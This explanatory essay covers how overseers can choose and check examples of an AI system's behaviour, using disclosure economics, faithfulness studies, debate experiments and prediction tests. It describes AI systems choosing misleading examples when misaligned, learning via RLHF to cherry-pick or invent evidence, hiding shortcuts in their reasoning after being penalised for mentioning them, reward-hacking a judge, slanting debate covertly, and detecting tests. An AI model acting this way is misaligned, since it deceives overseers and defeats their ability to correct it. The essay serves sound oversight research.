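Even people who choose examples honestly know different things. The engineers who wrote the delivery robot's weights can work out that it will drive over one patch of mud to avoid a four-step detour, but they may not know that the patch on one customer's route is a neighbour's flower bed. The overseer knows about the flowers but may not think to ask what the robot would do there.

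An auditor with access to the system could choose examples based on both what it finds there and what the people who will use the system tell it. How hard the auditor looks for faults may depend on who pays it. If the developer hires the auditor and can pick a different one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

The AI system itself is the most problematic choice for selecting the examples. If it is misaligned, examples that reveal this could lead people to change it, and it would then achieve less of its objective. Its incentive to choose misleading examples is therefore strongest when it is misaligned, which is also when the overseer most needs accurate ones.

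### Treating silence as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a selector with something to hide may be unable to hide it. Their argument applies only if the evidence is easy to reveal and the audience can verify it and assumes the worst about anything left out.

Suppose five developers have each put a robot through the same certified test. The robots passed 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of their runs. Each developer can publish its result or say nothing, but can't change it. If all five said nothing, an overseer would expect each robot to have scored the average, 80%. The developers with 90% and 100% therefore publish. The three silent robots now average 70%, so the developer with 80% publishes too. That leaves two robots with an average of 65%, and the developer with 70% publishes. Only the worst robot's developer is still silent, and the overseer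 can work out that robot's score.

The same reasoning applies to single runs. If the overseer knows that a robot made 100 recorded runs and its developer shows her only 90, she should assume that the other ten went badly, because the developer would have shown any that went well.

This stops working when she doesn't know what evidence exists. Suppose there are five more developers whose robots are just as varied, but who never ran the test and so have nothing to publish. If the developers with 60% and 70% also stay silent, the seven robots without published results average about 76%. The developer with 70% now looks better by saying nothing, while the one with 80% still gains by publishing. The overseer therefore can't tell the two worst robots from the untested ones, however carefully she reasons.

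It also fails if she can't verify what she sees. If developers could report any score they liked, all of them would report 100%, and she would again expect 80% from each.

Real audiences are often less sceptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback. An overseer rarely gets such feedback, because she may learn what a developer left out only after something has gone wrong.

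People sometimes withhold favorable information too. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked ones the most likely. The restaurants with the best hygiene ratings also withheld them. An overseer who always assumed that undisclosed information was unfavorable would have misjudged both the schools and the restaurants.

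The overseer should know how much evidence exists. If every run goes into a numbered log that the developer can't edit, she can see any gap in the numbers and reasonably hold it against the developer. No log can reveal what an AI system leaves out about itself, because the overseer can't count the revealing cases that the system could have mentioned.

### Models as their own explainers

Language models do seem to know something about themselves that outsiders don't. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Five other models then predicted what each would answer about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured

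gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An overseer who saw only the first case would have had a true example with a plausible explanation, and would have predicted the second one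 wrongly.

Mayne and colleagues found little sign that the models were generally hiding prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation had changed, but not if race or sex had. The models may have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. A model that selected its own examples could make the same mistake without a motive to mislead.

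Training can also reward a model for choosing misleading evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using rewards from a program that imitated people's judgments. The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to check each answer. The readers accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers from before training and 65.1% from after, although its accuracy had barely improved. The model had learned to select evidence that supported its answers or make it up.

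*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and the program that supplied the reward wasn't given the stories. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't rerun the version that produced the 65.1% figure or repeat the tests with people.

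The readers in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but the study is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. It is better evidence about training in which the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't check it. An overseer who rewards a system for explanations she can't check would partly recreate those conditions.

An AI can be persuasive without being right. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) cites evidence that models persuade by supplying a lot of relevant material, and suggests that apparent facts may work as well as real ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers. Each adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the stronger ones made the judges less accurate.

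Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative, even though the model produces it before its answer and doesn't address it to the overseer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

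Google's safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that this was a small run, not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which makes the penalty the likely cause.

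A developer that wants its model to help choose examples should avoid rewarding it for selections that reassure people. The model's suggestions are still useful as leads, because if it proposes a case in which it would behave badly, anyone can run the case to check. The overseer learns very little if the model proposes no such cases.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A developer could publish its selection rule before running the system, such as "the first ten runs on grids with at least one patch of mud". The overseer would then know how the examples were chosen and could calculate what they imply, without guessing whether someone had left out the failures.

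The rule for choosing examples has to specify which random draw will be used, as well as the sampling method. Suppose a developer promises to show ten random runs of a robot that fails 30% of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is about 3%. If the developer secretly draws 25 sets of ten and publishes the best, the chance that at least one set is perfect is 51%. To prevent this, an auditor could pick the random numbers after the developer has committed to the rule.

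This takes little effort, but a fixed rule leaves no room to follow up on surprises. If the third run shows the robot hesitating beside a flower bed, the rule still requires seven more runs on mud. The developer can publish a second rule for further tests, as long as it reports the results of the first. Even a rule that sounds fair can be biased from the start. For example, if the rule is "grids with at least one patch of mud" and none of those grids has flowers, the examples will never show what the robot does to flowers.

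### Mixing in random examples

Random examples show how often a system fails, while chosen ones can show failures too rare to turn up in a small sample. An overseer needs both, labelled by how they were chosen. Suppose a developer chooses ten good runs, an auditor adds ten at random, and three of the random ones are failures. Without labels, the overseer sees three failures in 20 runs and may estimate a failure rate of 15%, when the rate in the random sample is 30%.

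She can also use the labels to judge the developer. If the runs it chose look far better than the random ones, she has reason to discount whatever else it shows her.

The main drawback of random sampling is the time it takes her, since most random runs of a competent system are uneventful. She would need to watch about 3,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault, as calculated earlier. A random sample also represents only the collection it comes from. If the developer recorded its runs in an empty car park, a random sample of them won't show how the system behaves around flower beds.

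### Requiring every type of behaviour

A coverage rule requires at least one example of each type of behaviour. Huang and colleagues' driving experiment gives some support for this, because people tended to misjudge a strategy when they had seen only its opposite. Under such a rule, a developer would have to show at least one merge behind another vehicle.

The AI could still choose the most flattering example of each type. Drawing examples at random within each type prevents this but requires many more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1 of every 100 runs, a person would need to watch 299 runs. Checking 20 types for faults that rare would take 5,980 runs, more than a person could watch.

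Coverage can also distort an overseer's sense of how common each behaviour is. If the car merges behind another vehicle in one of every 100 merges and she sees one example of each kind of merge, she may think both kinds are equally common. Telling her how often each kind occurs would correct this.

The more serious problem is that the list of types can't be complete, even if the developer, the auditor and the overseer each add to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes coverage evaluations of its safeguards against misuse, with separate sections for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which people already know to look for. Before OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins, nobody at the company would have put creature words on a list of behaviours to cover.

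### A second selector with the opposite aim

An overseer could also ask a second selector to make the opposite case. If the developer picks runs that make the robot look careful, the second selector looks for runs that make it look careless. A single run in which the robot crosses a flower bed is enough to disprove the claim that it always avoids flowers.

The two selections together show what the system can do but not how often. A robot that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 30% of the time could each supply one good run and one bad one, so the overseer still needs a random sample. She also needs an opponent with access to the same runs and a real incentive to find failures, so this safeguard takes more resources than the others so far.

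The closest experiments are on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They test factual claims instead of examples of behaviour. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate can beat a single adviser when it brings out evidence from a text the judge can't see. An overseer who can't look through all the runs herself is in a similar position to that judge.

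In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after people heard two opposed AI advisers, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single adviser that was right half the time. A single adviser was most dangerous when it argued against people who had started out right, and only 49.3% of those judgments were still right afterwards. The 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so the results are less certain than they would be with 896 independent sessions.

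The latest study with people is less encouraging than its headline result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not improve with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

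The percentages for debate correspond to 92 people, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is about 47% to 67%. Debate clearly improved these people's judgments, but they may have ended up no better than a coin toss. They had also started out about ten percentage points lower than the people with a single adviser. The difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

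Combining judgments seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues regrouped people's answers and weighted the votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. An organization could therefore have several overseers judge separately and then vote, though it would have to pay for their time.

Replacing the overseers with a weaker AI model would save that time, but the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.068).

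Selectors that learn to win can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize its own solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to make the judge accept wrong answers. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was slightly higher (74.7%, compared with 72.6%). But in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing very long criticisms. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which could also cut short a valid criticism. A selector arguing against a developer might likewise overwhelm the overseer with minor faults unless she limits how many it can show.

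*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that, even when the verdict is correct, a debater can convey a good deal about an unrelated matter over many rounds by slanting each statement too slightly to lose. Similarly, two selectors could settle whether the delivery robot avoids mud while one of them uses its examples to suggest something about flower beds, which are not in dispute. Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent slant across several rounds, which leaves less room for this but gives the judge more work.

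### Predictions on cases the selector did not pick

The other safeguards restrict how someone chooses the examples. A prediction test checks what the overseer has learned from them, so it can catch a misleading lesson whether it came from a dishonest developer, a misaligned system or an honest mistake. Suppose a seller has shown the overseer the delivery robot carefully going round several patches of mud. An auditor then gives her a grid where avoiding a flower bed would take four extra steps. She predicts that the robot will go round the flowers. When it drives over them, she learns that the lesson was inadequate.

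The seller must not choose the test cases or know them in advance, since he could then teach her only those answers. The auditor's choice also affects the result. Hong and Roth varied questions in seven ways and found that the measured benefit of a model's explanations depended on which way they used. When they added background facts to the question, the stronger of their two AI stand-ins for people was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for improvement.

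Mayne and colleagues tested predictions on real records that differed from the original in at most two respects, because changing only one fact at a time can miss how facts interact, while random edits can produce cases that would never arise. Cases that differ too much may test the predictor's general knowledge instead of what she learned from the explanation. For the delivery robot, an auditor could take grids from the customer's own neighbourhood and compare her predictions before and after the lesson. Without the earlier predictions, a high score might only mean that the robot does what anyone would expect.

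Someone has to run the system on every test case, and the overseer has to make enough predictions for her score to be informative. If she gets 18 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy runs from 68% to 99%. Twenty ordinary cases are also unlikely to include a rare fault, so the auditor should add cases where a mistake would do the most harm and score them separately.

Like other behavioural tests, a prediction test can't protect the overseer from a system that detects when people are testing it. Drawing some test cases from ordinary use, after she has written down her predictions, would make the test harder to detect, provided that the system can't identify which cases are part of the test.
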